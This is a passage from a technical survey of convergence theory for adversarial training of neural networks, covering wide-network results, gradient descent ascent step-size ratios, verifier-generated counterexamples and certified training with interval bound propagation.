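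The two results differ in how far the weights may move. Zhang and colleagues use smaller starting weights and a different output scale. In the units of the vulnerability theorem, each weight vector in their robust network may be up to R/m^(1/6) from its starting value, compared with C₀/√m in the vulnerability theorem. At a width of 10¹² and with R = C₀, that is 10,000 times as far. The distinction between training and test inputs does not explain the different results, because the vulnerability theorem covers any input fixed before the random initialization, including training inputs.

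The same rescaling shows why the larger distance helps. Zhang and colleagues' output weights of ±m^(−1/3) shrink the random starting function, reducing its slope to roughly √d/m^(1/3), about 0.006 in this example. The learned part of the function still produces outputs near the labels, so the random slope, which made the other networks fragile, becomes negligible. Both networks are lazy, meaning that they are nearly linear in their weights.

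Wang, Mianjy and colleagues also suggest that Gao and colleagues' Assumption 5.2 may be false, setting aside some differences between the two networks as potentially unimportant. One difference matters, however, because Gao and colleagues start their two-layer network with pairs of identical hidden units whose output weights have opposite signs. The pairs cancel, so the starting network outputs zero everywhere and has zero slope. The lower bound of √d/4 then fails, and so does the proof of vulnerability that depends on it. The objection is stronger against Gao and colleagues' theorem for deep networks, which has no such pairing, because the best robust loss near the initial weights could well be large, as Zhang and colleagues also note.

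The vulnerability theorem also restricts the width m, which must lie between d^2.4 and a multiple of exp(d^0.24). For d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the lower limit is 8.8 million and the upper limit is 141 times an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, the range is empty until d reaches about 3 million.

The experiments are more persuasive. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues trained networks with PGD to distinguish MNIST images of 0 and 1, scaled to length 1, and projected every weight vector back to within a fixed distance of its starting value. With 1,000 units and a distance limit of 10/√m, robust accuracy fell to zero once the perturbation was slightly larger than 5/√d. They then varied the limit with d fixed at 784 and the perturbation at 0.2. Robust accuracy quickly fell to zero when the limit was below about 25/√m, but slightly above that the networks resisted PGD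 completely. The random slope is of order √784 = 28, so the transition comes roughly where the learned part of the output can grow to outweigh it.

### Evidence that the kernel moves

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, tested how well the lazy picture describes actual training and found that it worked well for wide two-layer networks trained without an attack. They computed adversarial examples from the kernel alone, using the architecture and the training data but not the trained weights. These examples lowered accuracy about as much as attacks on the network itself, eventually to 0% on a task of telling cars from planes.

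Wide-network theory predicts a constant kernel, but when an ordinary convolutional network was adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, its kernel rotated quickly in the first epochs and moved farther than in standard training. After a few epochs it nearly stopped changing, much earlier than in standard training, where the kernel also grew far larger. Adversarial training shifted the kernel's weight toward its largest components. In separate tests on fixed kernels, the largest components tended to be the robust ones.

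This is strong evidence against applying the theorems to practical networks from their random start, because the network appears to become robust partly by changing the features that the proofs hold fixed. The later phase is more encouraging, because the online-learning argument needs only a region of weight space that contains a robust network and where the output is nearly linear in the weights. The weights after a few epochs might be a better centre for such a region than random ones. Proving this would require showing near-linearity around trained weights at all allowed inputs, and the existing proofs rely on random initial weights for that property.

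### Robust overfitting in the wide limit

Long adversarial training can reduce robustness on test images, a problem known as robust overfitting. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, credit Rice and colleagues (2020) with discovering it and offer an explanation based on the NTK. They prove that as the width of every layer and the number of input coordinates go to infinity, a network under adversarial training follows its linear approximation for any fixed length of time.

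For squared loss, the linear model has an explicit solution. Let X be the training inputs, y their labels and K the kernel. After training for time t, the output is:

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−K(X, X) Ξ(t))) (f₀(X) − y)

In ordinary training, the matrix Ξ(t) is t times the identity. Under attack and at infinite width, it is still diagonal, but each entry corresponds to a training point and grows faster the more strongly the attack perturbs that point. At intermediate times, these differences in growth are the attack's only effect on the trained network. If every entry grows without bound, the exponential term vanishes and the network converges to the one that ordinary training would have produced. Fu and Wang call this degeneration. For finite widths, their argument assumes that the perturbations are small.

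Their attack explains much of this. To make the mathematics tractable, Fu and Wang replace the bounded search with a continuous gradient ascent that starts at the clean input and runs for a fixed time. Once the network fits the clean input exactly, the squared loss and its gradient are both zero there, so the attack cannot leave its starting point. The attack loss is then zero at every training point, as a convergence theorem for attack loss would guarantee, but the network is no more robust than one trained without attacks. PGD from a random start would usually begin where the gradient is nonzero, so the degeneration may not carry over to standard adversarial training. It also differs from robust overfitting, which is a loss of robustness on test images, because a degenerate network would be fragile around its training images as well.

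Fu and Wang turned the formula into a training method for infinitely wide networks. The method adjusts the clocks directly on 2,000 held-out images under PGD. They compared it with the plain kernel solution and with adversarial training of finite networks, using 12,000 CIFAR-10 images in total. The table gives percent accuracy on test images under PGD at r = 8/255.

| Network | Plain kernel | Adjusted clocks | Finite network, adversarial training |
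|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 2.8 | 23.5 | 26.9 |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 4.7 | 21.9 | 21.1 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 1.3 | 26.8 | 12.6 |

A fixed kernel can therefore support some robustness, contrary to the strongest reading of the vulnerability results. But the finite networks are a weak baseline, because adversarial training of the deepest ones, with 8 or 10 layers, mostly ended at 10% accuracy, no better than random guessing among ten classes.

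Other analyses do not rely on a fixed kernel. Fu and Wang cite an analysis by Li and Li (2023) of how a two-layer convolutional network learns features under attack. In that analysis, the network gradually memorizes the random noise in individual training examples. Mianjy and Arora's guarantee holds at any width, but it assumes linearly separable data.

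## Short attacks and the ratio of the two step sizes

One way to save computing time in adversarial training is to spread the attack over many rounds. The training program keeps the latest attacked input x_t for each training point. In every round it takes one gradient step from x_t to raise the loss and one step from θ_t to lower it. This method is gradient descent ascent, or GDA:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇_θ g(θ_t, x_t)

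x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α ∇ₓ g(θ_t, x_t) )

The attack stops before completion in every round, so the attack gap is not guaranteed to be small at each update. Convergence depends on how fast the parameters move compared with the attack, which the ratio α/η controls.

### Why equal steps cycle

Take Cevher's example again, with loss θx′, x′ between −1 and 1, and robust loss |θ|. With η = α = 0.5, each round replaces θ by θ − 0.5x′ and x′ by x′ + 0.5θ, clipped to the interval. Starting from θ = 0.4 and x′ = 0:

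| Updates made | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.18 | −0.48 | −0.73 | −0.87 | −0.82 | −0.56 | −0.09 |
| x′ | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.28 | −0.09 | −0.53 | −0.94 | −1.00 |

After three updates θ is close to its best value, 0, but x′ has grown to 0.55 in response to the earlier, larger values of θ. x′ stays positive for three updates after θ turns negative, pushing θ further from 0 each time. The robust loss climbs to 0.87, more than twice its starting value. Later peaks are between 1.4 and 1.5, and the oscillation does not die out.

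Making the two equal step sizes smaller doesn't fix this. Until x′ reaches the edge of its interval, every round multiplies θ² + x′² by 1 + η², which exceeds 1 for any step size η.

Making η smaller than α reduces the swings in θ. When both steps are small, θ²/η + x′²/α stays almost constant while x′ is inside the interval. If θ crosses zero while x′ = 1, this sum equals 1/α, so θ then swings out to about √(η/α). Keeping α at 0.5 and cutting η to 0.005 shrinks the swings to about 0.1.

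Curvature of the loss in the input also damps the cycle. If the loss is θx′ − x′², an attack step with α = 0.5 moves any x′ exactly to the worst input for the value of θ before its update. From the same start, with both step sizes equal to 0.5, θ takes the values 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.125 and 0.075.

### The two-timescale theorem

Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, proved that a large enough ratio makes GDA converge even if the loss is not convex in θ. Let β now be the Lipschitz constant of the whole gradient, in θ and x′ together, and let the loss be μ-strongly concave in x′. The condition number is κ = β/μ. Up to constants, their theorem sets

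α = 1/β and η = 1/(κ²β),

so the parameter step is smaller than the attack step by a factor of κ². If D is the diameter of the allowed set and Δ = φ(θ₀) − min φ, GDA reaches a point with ‖∇φ(θ)‖ ≤ ε within a number of updates of order:

(κ²βΔ + κβ²D²)/ε²

The proof follows the squared distance δ_t between x_t and the current worst input. Strong concavity keeps the worst input from moving more than κ times as far as the parameters, and each attack step removes a fixed share of the remaining distance. Together these give

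δ_t ≤ γδ_{t−1} + b‖∇φ(θ_{t−1})‖²

with γ below 1 and with b small if η is small. Over the whole run, the attack's errors then add up to only a small part of the squared gradients, and descent makes up for them. The bound therefore has no floor, whereas Wang and colleagues' theorem has one for any fixed attack quality c. GDA's attack improves as training slows down, because the worst input moves less.

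If β = 12, μ = 0.5 and Δ = 2, then κ = 24, the ratio is 576 and η is about 0.00015. For a CIFAR-10 box with r = 8/255 and a target of ε² = 0.1, the formula gives about 560,000 updates, each over the full training set, with the hidden constants set to 1. With batches of 128 from 50,000 images, each stored perturbation is updated only once every 390 or so parameter updates, and may be badly out of date by its next step. The paper's version for noisy gradients needs on the order of κ³/ε⁴ gradient evaluations.

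Running the attack almost to convergence before each parameter update also takes about κ²/ε² gradient evaluations, up to a logarithmic factor. One long attack followed by a large parameter step is therefore roughly interchangeable with many short attacks with small parameter steps. Lin and colleagues trained ELU networks on Sinha and colleagues' penalized loss, and compared GDA with a method that takes 20 attack steps per update. Both used an attack step size of α = 0.001, but the parameter step size was 0.001 for the long attack and 0.00005 for GDA, so the parameter step size per attack step was the same. GDA reached higher test accuracy in the same time on all three image datasets.

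If the loss is concave but not strongly concave, the worst input can jump even when θ barely moves, as it does from 1 to −1 in Cevher's example. The proof therefore cannot usefully track the distance to the worst input, and relies instead on φ changing slowly. It divides training into blocks and compares the attack in each block with the worst input at the block's start. This requires a step-size ratio of order 1/ε⁴ and a number of gradient evaluations of order 1/ε⁶, or 1/ε⁸ with noise. Without noise, halving ε takes 64 times as many evaluations. The guarantee covers only the gradient of the Moreau envelope.

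Both theorems guarantee that some iterate of θ is nearly stationary. The last iterate may not be, and x_t may keep changing, so the theorems don't conflict with the cycles above.

The paper gives robust training of neural networks as an example of a problem that is concave in the input. This is wrong in general, because a ReLU network's loss has convex pieces. An expanded version, *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024), drops the assumption of a Lipschitz gradient and mentions ReLU networks as a motivation. It obtains rates of about 1/ε⁶ under strong concavity and 1/ε⁸ under plain concavity. But it still requires concavity in the input and weak convexity in θ, and ReLU networks can violate weak convexity as well, as the single-unit example in the section on attacks with a known gap shows.

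### Exact best responses that never settle

The parameters can also change too fast for even a perfect attack to keep up. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies training that alternates between finding the exact worst inputs for the current classifier and fitting the classifier to those inputs until it reaches the optimum.

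The classifier is linear, with weights w, and predicts the label y = ±1 as the sign of w · x. It minimizes the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w · x) plus (λ/2)‖w‖². Given the label, the features are independent and feature i has mean ym_i. The attack can change each feature by up to r, and the worst change to feature i is −yr · sign(w_i), the same for every example of a class. A feature is non-robust if |m_i| ≤ r, which means the attack can cancel or reverse its average relation to the label.

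Suppose that m_i = 0.01, r = 0.02 and w_i is positive. The attack moves the feature's mean in the positive class from 0.01 to −0.01. On the attacked data, the feature now predicts the opposite label, so the refitted weight is no longer positive. If the weight is negative, the next attack moves the mean from 0.01 to 0.03, and the weight turns positive again. Each refit changes a non-robust weight by at least its current size. Balcan and colleagues prove that if there are enough non-robust features with means below r/2, and λ is large enough, the weights never converge.

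In a test with 2,000 features that had the values above, plus one robust feature that matches the label 70% of the time, alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Substituting the formula for the worst change into the robust loss and minimizing it directly gave 70% on both.

A robust equilibrium exists nonetheless. In it, the attack shifts each robust feature by the full r against the label, and each non-robust feature by only its own mean, so that the non-robust features carry no information on average. The best classifier for these data gives the non-robust features zero weight. Changing the attack then cannot increase the loss, since a change to a feature with zero weight has no effect on it. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has this classifier.

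The difficulty is again that many attacks are equally good against the robust classifier, and fully refitting the classifier leaves it unchanged only if the attack used happens to be the right one.

Small gradient steps avoid the problem, even with the same attack. The robust loss is convex in w here, so the subgradient argument from the section on tied inputs gives convergence with shrinking steps. Consistent with this, alternating training with one gradient step per attack was about as robust as direct minimization in an experiment on the MNIST digits 0 and 1. Its robust accuracy fell by 10 points with two steps per attack and by almost 20 with three. With one step, the two methods compute the same gradient by Danskin's theorem, so their similar robustness is expected, although Balcan and colleagues call it surprising. Any steps after the first use an attack computed for earlier weights.

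### Reusing gradients within the attack

Another way to cut the cost is to make each attack step cheaper. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

∇ₓ g(θ, x′) = J(x′)ᵀ p

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the first layer and p is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. Computing p takes a full pass through the network, while J involves only one layer. The algorithm YOPO-m-n ("You Only Propagate Once") computes p m times per attack and takes n steps with each value. YOPO-5-3, for example, takes 15 attack steps for the price of about five.

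Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, proved a convergence theorem for this algorithm. Their bound on the mean squared gradient of the robust loss has the usual term that vanishes with more updates, plus a floor of the form:

A(1 − μ/L_xx)^(mn+1) + C(n − 1)²

The first part falls as the attack takes more steps, and the second comes from using an outdated p. With μ/L_xx = 0.1 and m = 5, raising n from 3 to 10 cuts the power in the first part from 0.19 to 0.005 but raises (n − 1)² from 4 to 81. More full passes always help, but more reused steps help only up to a point. If the first layer is nearly linear, J hardly changes, and n reused steps amount to one step n times as long. Seidman and colleagues found that robust accuracy on MNIST dropped quickly once n was too large.

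The exact constants are less trustworthy. One lemma states an error of order δ where its proof supports only √δ, although correcting it doesn't change the dependence on m and n. A more serious problem is that the proof bounds the input gradient by the attack gap. This works only if the gradient is zero at the worst input, which is usually not the case when that input is on the edge of the allowed set. The theorem also assumes strong concavity and excludes ReLU.

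### Restarting the attack

In the cycling example, x′ lags because it carries over from one round to the next. If the attack instead restarts from x′ = 0 each round and takes one step of size 0.5, it returns x′ = 0.5θ. A parameter step with η = 0.5 then multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ shrinks toward 0 instead of cycling.

Here the attack loss is 0.5θ², whose full derivative is θ. The usual update holds x′ fixed and uses only 0.5θ. Differentiating through the attack, as Fiez and colleagues do, therefore halves θ at each update. They observed the same pattern in a similar two-variable problem, where ordinary GDA cycles. With a restarted ten-step attack, both updates converged, and the one using the full derivative converged faster.

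Fiez and colleagues' theorem for restarted attacks does not need concavity, but its constants depend heavily on the attack's length. Suppose the attack takes K plain gradient steps of size α on a loss whose gradient has Lipschitz constant β. A change in θ can then move the attack's output by up to (1 + αβ)^K times the size of the change. With αβ = 1 and K = 10 this factor is 1,024, and the bound on how fast the attack's derivative changes involves its square, about a million. Under concavity the first factor is αβK, and under strong concavity it is the condition number κ for any K. Without concavity, the theoretical guarantees are therefore stronger for shorter attacks, although Fiez and colleagues saw no exponential growth in practice.

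Projection onto the allowed set breaks the smoothness that the theorem requires. Training on MNIST therefore used ten ascent steps and no projection. Averaged over five runs, the full derivative gave better robustness to gradient ascent and Adam attacks than the usual update did. The comparison does not cover PGD in a fixed box.

### Lower bounds and adaptive steps in 2026

Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, shows that the ratio κ² used in the proofs is necessary, up to a constant factor, when concavity is replaced by the PŁ condition. Under this condition, every stationary input is a global maximum. For any fixed ratio below a certain multiple of κ², there is a loss on which GDA circles forever, even though the gradients are exact and the robust loss is a quadratic bowl. Because the PŁ condition is weaker than strong concavity,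 this doesn't settle whether strongly concave losses also need such a large ratio.

A ratio above κ² only slows the parameters down. At the best ratio, and with gradient noise of variance σ², Ha proves that GDA needs a number of updates of order

κ²/ε² + κ⁴σ²/ε⁴

apart from factors for β and the starting loss. An existing method called Smoothed-AGDA, which also pulls the parameters toward a running average, needs only about κ/ε² + κ²σ²/ε⁴. For κ = 24, the noise term is 576 times smaller. GDA suffers because noise in the attack leaks into the parameters, and if the ratio is well above κ², the resulting error takes longer to remove than to create. The lower bound covers fixed ratios with step sizes that never increase, so a more flexible schedule could still do better.

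GDA's known rates are also suboptimal under plain concavity. In *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) prove that a broad class of gradient methods needs at least order 1/ε³ evaluations without noise and 1/ε⁶ with noise. More complicated algorithms already achieve these rates, up to a logarithmic factor in the case without noise. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, Lin and colleagues' guarantees for GDA require 1,000 times as many evaluations as the lower bound without noise and 100 times as many with noise.

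All these step sizes depend on β and μ, which nobody knows for a real network. The usual remedy in minimization is a line search, which tries a step and shortens it if the objective doesn't fall enough. In GDA the loss is no guide, since one player lowers it while the other raises it. Ma, Xiao and Zhang (2026), in *Line-search and Adaptive Step Sizes for Nonconvex-strongly-concave Minimax Optimization*, measure progress with a different function:

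h(θ, x′) = g(θ, x′) + (b/2)‖∇ₓ g(θ, x′)‖²

For b > 1/μ, the minima of h are the solutions of the min-max problem. With the loss θx′ − x′² and b = 1, h equals θ²/4 + (x′ − θ/2)², which is the robust loss plus the squared distance from x′ to the worst input. Computing h requires no inner maximization. One version of the algorithm works without knowing μ and still takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations. On robust regression problems, the method beat gradient descent ascent (GDA) with fixed step sizes. The theory requires the loss to be strongly concave in the input and the input to be unconstrained, so it does not cover inputs restricted to a box.

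Gao and Liu (2026), in *An Efficient Stochastic First-Order Algorithm for Nonconvex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization*, address the missing β differently. They let the curvature grow with the gradient and give every parameter step the same length, so a steep spot in the loss can't move the parameters too far for the attack to keep up. Their method needs about 1/ε⁴ gradient evaluations with a constant batch size, whereas Lin and colleagues' theorem requires batches that grow like 1/ε². Gao and Liu also assume strong concavity and that the attack starts close to the worst input.

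### Losses that are not concave in the input

| Result | Loss as a function of the input | Hard limit on the input | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | concave or strongly concave | yes | robust loss |
| Seidman and colleagues | strongly concave | only if the worst input is inside | robust loss |
| Ma and colleagues | strongly concave | no | robust loss |
| Gao and Liu | strongly concave | optional | robust loss |
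| Ha, with earlier upper bounds | PŁ condition | no | robust loss |
| Fiez and colleagues | any smooth loss | no | attack loss |

In the last column, convergence means that training reaches a nearly stationary point of that loss. Only the results in the last two rows apply to losses that are not concave in the input. The PŁ condition still rules out local maxima below the global maximum, where an attack could get stuck. Fiez and colleagues allow such maxima, but only for the attack loss.

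Neither result covers a ReLU network trained with one sign step inside a box, the setting in which catastrophic overfitting occurs.

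## Which assumptions a verifier's counterexamples meet

Adversarial training can use counterexamples from a formal verifier instead of inputs found by PGD. Convergence proofs rely on different assumptions about the attack, so whether a given proof still applies depends on which counterexample the verifier returns.

### Three kinds of search

Let s(θ, x′) be the satisfaction function of a network with parameters θ at the input x′. The verification problem is:

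minimize s(θ, x′) over all x′ in B

If s is negative, x′ is a counterexample, and −s is the size of its violation. Besides falsifiers such as PGD, Boetius and colleagues distinguish two kinds of verifier:

- An optimal verifier always returns a global minimizer, so its counterexample has the largest violation.
- An early-exit verifier stops at the first counterexample it meets, however small the violation.

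If the specification holds around a training point, an early-exit verifier has no counterexample to return. The training program can then use the clean input, which is always allowed.

Most available tools stop once they find a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a tool earned full points for any valid counterexample, with no reward for a larger violation. Several tools also begin with a quick search. NNV evaluates a fixed number of sample inputs before attempting a proof, and a baseline called SuperSimple runs PGD first. The counterexample a verifier returns is therefore often one that an attack found, and the verifier adds most when the attack finds nothing.

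### Branch and bound with a proven gap

Many complete verifiers use branch and bound. In the version that *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes, the algorithm looks for the global minimum of s:

1. For each region of the allowed set, compute a lower bound on s from a simplified model of the network, and an upper bound by running the network on some input in the region.
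2. Discard every region whose lower bound exceeds the lowest upper bound found so far.
3. Split a remaining region, for example according to whether a particular ReLU unit is on or off.
4. Stop when the lowest remaining lower bound is within e of the lowest upper bound.

Suppose the best input so far has s = −0.40, and two regions remain, with lower bounds of −0.43 and −0.10. The algorithm discards the region with the bound −0.10, because no input there can have s below −0.40. The true minimum lies between −0.43 and −0.40, so the best input's value of s is within 0.03 of it. The logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−s)) changes by at most 1 per unit of s, so the attack gap is also at most 0.03.

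This is exactly the attack Jin and colleagues' theorem assumes. The user chooses e before the search starts, so the theorem's floor of 4βe is no longer unknown.

The theorem also assumes that the loss has a Lipschitz gradient in θ, which isn't true for ReLU networks. It is true for networks with smooth activations if their weights stay bounded, and some verifiers support such networks. For example, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, supports tanh and sigmoid units. A tanh network small enough to verify at every update could therefore satisfy every assumption of the theorem.

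Verifiers usually stop before they have proved such a gap. To decide only whether a counterexample exists, the algorithm can start with an upper bound of 0, which discards every region already proved safe. It then stops as soon as any input gives a value below 0, as *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes. The *E-Globe* verifier (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) can return an interval of chosen width around the minimum, but it also stops at the first counterexample. Unless the user asks for the exact gap, it also stops once the lower bound reaches zero.

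E-Globe also computes upper bounds with a standard nonlinear solver instead of PGD. It writes each ReLU unit's input as p − q, where p and q are non-negative and their product is zero, so p is the unit's output. The solver searches over inputs and units together. Any solution that meets these constraints is a real evaluation of the network, so its value of s is a valid upper bound. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Li and colleagues found much tighter upper bounds this way than with PGD. The solver can still stop at a local minimum, and only the lower bound indicates how far that is from the global one.

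### What an early exit leaves unknown

Let the loss be the size of the violation, or zero if there is none. If the worst input has s = −3 and an early-exit verifier returns an input with s = −0.001, the robust loss is 3, the attack loss is 0.001 and the attack gap is 2.999. In the numerical example for Jin and colleagues' theorem, the bound was already uninformative at a gap of 0.1.

An early-exit verifier still has one advantage over PGD, because with this loss its attack loss is zero only if the robust loss is zero. A complete search must return a counterexample if one exists, so it cannot get stuck at a harmless input as the attack in Liang and colleagues' example did.

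The table compares the three sources for each convergence result. The comparison is for a loss that depends only on s and rises as s falls, so an optimal verifier returns the input with the highest loss. The last column lists what a ReLU network would still lack.

| Result | What the attack must return | Optimal verifier | Early-exit verifier | Falsifier | Still unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danskin's theorem | an exact worst input | yes | no | no guarantee | smoothness in θ near the worst inputs; a single worst input, for a gradient |
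| Latorre and colleagues, descent direction | a sample close to every worst input | only one worst input | no | no guarantee | smooth activations |
| Jin and colleagues | a loss within a known gap e of the maximum | yes, with e = 0 | only a gap as large as the violation | gap unknown | Lipschitz gradient in θ |
| Wang, Ma and colleagues | an input with FOSC at most c | yes, with c = 0 | no guarantee, but easy to measure | no guarantee, but easy to measure | strong concavity in the input |
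| Pauwels | a global maximizer | yes | no | no guarantee | gradients from the stricter formula |
| Lin and colleagues | one gradient step from the stored input | no | no | yes, if built this way | concavity in the input, weak convexity in θ |
| Fiez and colleagues | an input that moves smoothly with θ | no | no | only without sign steps or projection | smooth activations |
| Gao and colleagues | any allowed input | yes | yes | yes | enormous width, a robust network near the start |
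| Zhang and colleagues | any allowed input | yes | yes | yes | enormous width, well-separated training points |

An optimal verifier removes the attack gap, but the robust loss still has kinks, so training with a fixed step size can still cycle around a minimum, as it did in the one-weight model.

### A verified network from an attack loss below 1/n

For very wide networks, training lowers the attack loss no matter which allowed inputs the attack returns. If the attack is a complete verifier, a low enough attack loss means the network is verified. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues state this consequence; it is deduced here from their theorems.

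Take a network with one output f, labels y = ±1 and the loss |f − y|. The network misclassifies x′ if y f(x′) ≤ 0, and in that case:

|f(x′) − y| = 1 − y f(x′) ≥ 1

A counterexample at even one of the n training points therefore makes the attack loss at least 1/n. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers this loss and, with a target accuracy of ε = 1/(2n), guarantees that it is at most 1/(2n) at some update. At that update, the verifier finds no counterexample at any training point, so none exists there, because the verifier is complete.

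An early-exit verifier is enough, because even a barely misclassified input has a loss of 1. With PGD as the attack, the same theorem shows only that PGD found no counterexample. Training can also stop once the verifier has proved every training point robust, so there is no need to guess which update is good.

A network that passes verification may still have a high robust loss. For example, if y f is 0.01 at every allowed input, the network passes with a loss of 0.99.

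The argument needs several conditions that are hard to meet:

- The verifier must search around every training point at every update, using the current weights. Training on a stored list of old counterexamples is not covered.
- Every search must finish. A timeout leaves open whether a counterexample exists.
- All inputs, including attacked ones, must have length 1 and a last coordinate of 1/2. Extra coordinates can put ordinary data into this form, but one of them is a square root that the verifier must then handle.
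- The training points must be well separated, and the network must be wide enough for the theorem.

For 50,000 training points, ε is 0.00001. Even with R = 1, the rough width formula (R²/ε)²⁴ then gives 10^120 units, while the largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters. Verification can take too long even for networks of ordinary size. The time limit on the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark averages about 100 seconds per image, so one update on 50,000 images could take 58 days on one machine.

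Gao and colleagues' theorem for deep networks requires a smooth loss, and |f − y| has a kink at f = y. Replacing |f − y| with (f − y)²/2 when f is within 1 of y, and with |f − y| − 1/2 otherwise, removes the kink. A misclassified input then has a loss of at least 1/2, so an average attack loss below 1/(2n) means that all n training points are classified correctly under the attack. The theorem guarantees this if the best robust loss near the starting weights and the target accuracy ε are each below 1/(4n). With ten training points, the width R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ exceeds 160 billion units even when R = H = 1.

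Mianjy and Arora's setting allows a similar deduction at any width. They prove that the wrong-label probability at the attacked inputs becomes small, whichever attack is used. With a complete verifier as the attack, their separate theorem about the quality of PGD is unnecessary. The wrong label has probability at least 1/2 at any counterexample, so if its average probability over the returned inputs is p, at most a fraction 2p of the inputs can have a counterexample.

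Each update there uses one fresh example, so the numerical case with 309,000 updates would take 309,000 verifier calls. That is conceivable for a small network, but the setting covers only data that a linear classifier can already handle.

### Margin violations and cross-entropy

For a classifier with more than two classes, verifiers and training programs usually rank inputs differently. A verifier looks for an input at which some wrong class has a higher score than the right one. Training usually raises the cross-entropy, which depends on all the scores. Suppose that class 1 is correct and two allowed inputs give these scores:

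| Scores | Counterexample? | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.1, −5) | yes | 0.75 |
| (1, 0.9, 0.9) | no | 1.03 |

An optimal verifier returns the first input, which is the counterexample but does not have the highest loss. An attack that perfectly maximizes the cross-entropy therefore misses it and returns the second input.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the attack and the training program should have different objectives. The loss is an upper bound on the classification error, so minimizing it during training also limits the error, but an attack that raises this bound need not raise the error. They conclude that the attack should maximize the margin, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, while training continues to minimize the cross-entropy.

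Robey and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that if the largest margin over the allowed set is positive, the input that attains it is an adversarial example, and otherwise none exists. An optimal verifier computes this maximum. Their attack, BETA, runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the input with the highest margin. They report that BETA matches AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 classifiers and that training with it avoids robust overfitting. But BETA is a falsifier, so the proposition's guarantee does not extend to the inputs it finds.

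They also write that the maximum of the loss can be arbitrarily large without any adversarial example. This is too strong for cross-entropy with K classes, because if the right class has the highest score, its probability is at least 1/K and the loss is at most ln K. A misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2. Maximizing cross-entropy can therefore miss a counterexample only if the maximum lies between ln 2 and ln K, or 0.69 and 2.30 for ten classes. With two classes, both bounds equal ln 2, so the mismatch disappears.

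The same kind of calculation bounds the attack gap of an optimal verifier when training uses cross-entropy. At an input with margin v, the cross-entropy lies between ln(1 + e^v) and ln(1 + (K − 1)e^v). If v* is the largest margin over the allowed set, then:

e ≤ ln[ (1 + (K − 1)e^(v*)) / (1 + e^(v*)) ]

For ten classes, this is 0.05 when v* = −5, 1.61 when v* = 0, and never more than ln 9, about 2.20. Near the decision boundary, the gap may therefore be too large for Jin and colleagues' theorem, even with a perfect verifier. Danskin's theorem doesn't apply to Robey and colleagues' formulation either, because the input the attack finds does not maximize the loss that training differentiates.

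The gap disappears if the attack chooses both an input x′ and a wrong class j, and the training loss is changed to ln(1 + e^(z_j − z_y)), where z_j and z_y are the scores of the wrong and right classes. For a fixed x′ and j, this loss is smooth in the scores. It is largest where the margin z_j − z_y is largest, and an optimal verifier finds that point. The attack and the training program then have the same objective again, so the theorems for exact or nearly exact attacks apply if their other assumptions hold.

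### Training on an upper bound

A verifier's bounds can replace its counterexamples in training. Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the robust loss, usually computed by interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP starts with the range of each input coordinate and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. The ranges are quick to compute but can be loose. If two hidden units both output x, with x between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but IBP gives the range −1 to 1 because it treats the units as independent.

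Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, proved the first convergence theorem for this kind of training. They use the two-layer ReLU network of width m from the section on wide networks, with fixed output weights aₛ and trained weight vectors wₛ. For a training input x and a box of radius r, IBP gives this lower bound on y f:

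u = (1/√m) · [ Σ ReLU(wₛ · x − r‖wₛ‖₁) − Σ ReLU(wₛ · x + r‖wₛ‖₁) ]

The first sum covers the units with y aₛ = 1 and the second those with y aₛ = −1. In effect, every hidden unit gets its own worst input. Usually no single input produces all these values, so proofs that require the attack to return an allowed input do not apply directly.

The theorem assumes the logistic loss and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Every coordinate of a training input must lie between r and 1, and no allowed input of one training point may be parallel to an allowed input of another. The radius must also be small. Let δ be the permitted probability of failure, and λ₀ the smallest eigenvalue of the expected starting kernel matrix for the bounds u. Up to constants, the proof needs:

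- r below δ²λ₀²/(d^2.5 n⁴), along with a second limit of similar form;
- width m of at least [d^1.5 n⁴ / (δ²λ₀² − r d^2.5 n⁴)]².

The limit on r and the formula for the width given above follow from the steps of the proof. The published theorem has n³ instead of n⁴ in the limit on r, and its formula for the width has an extra factor δλ₀ in the numerator and a plus sign in the denominator.

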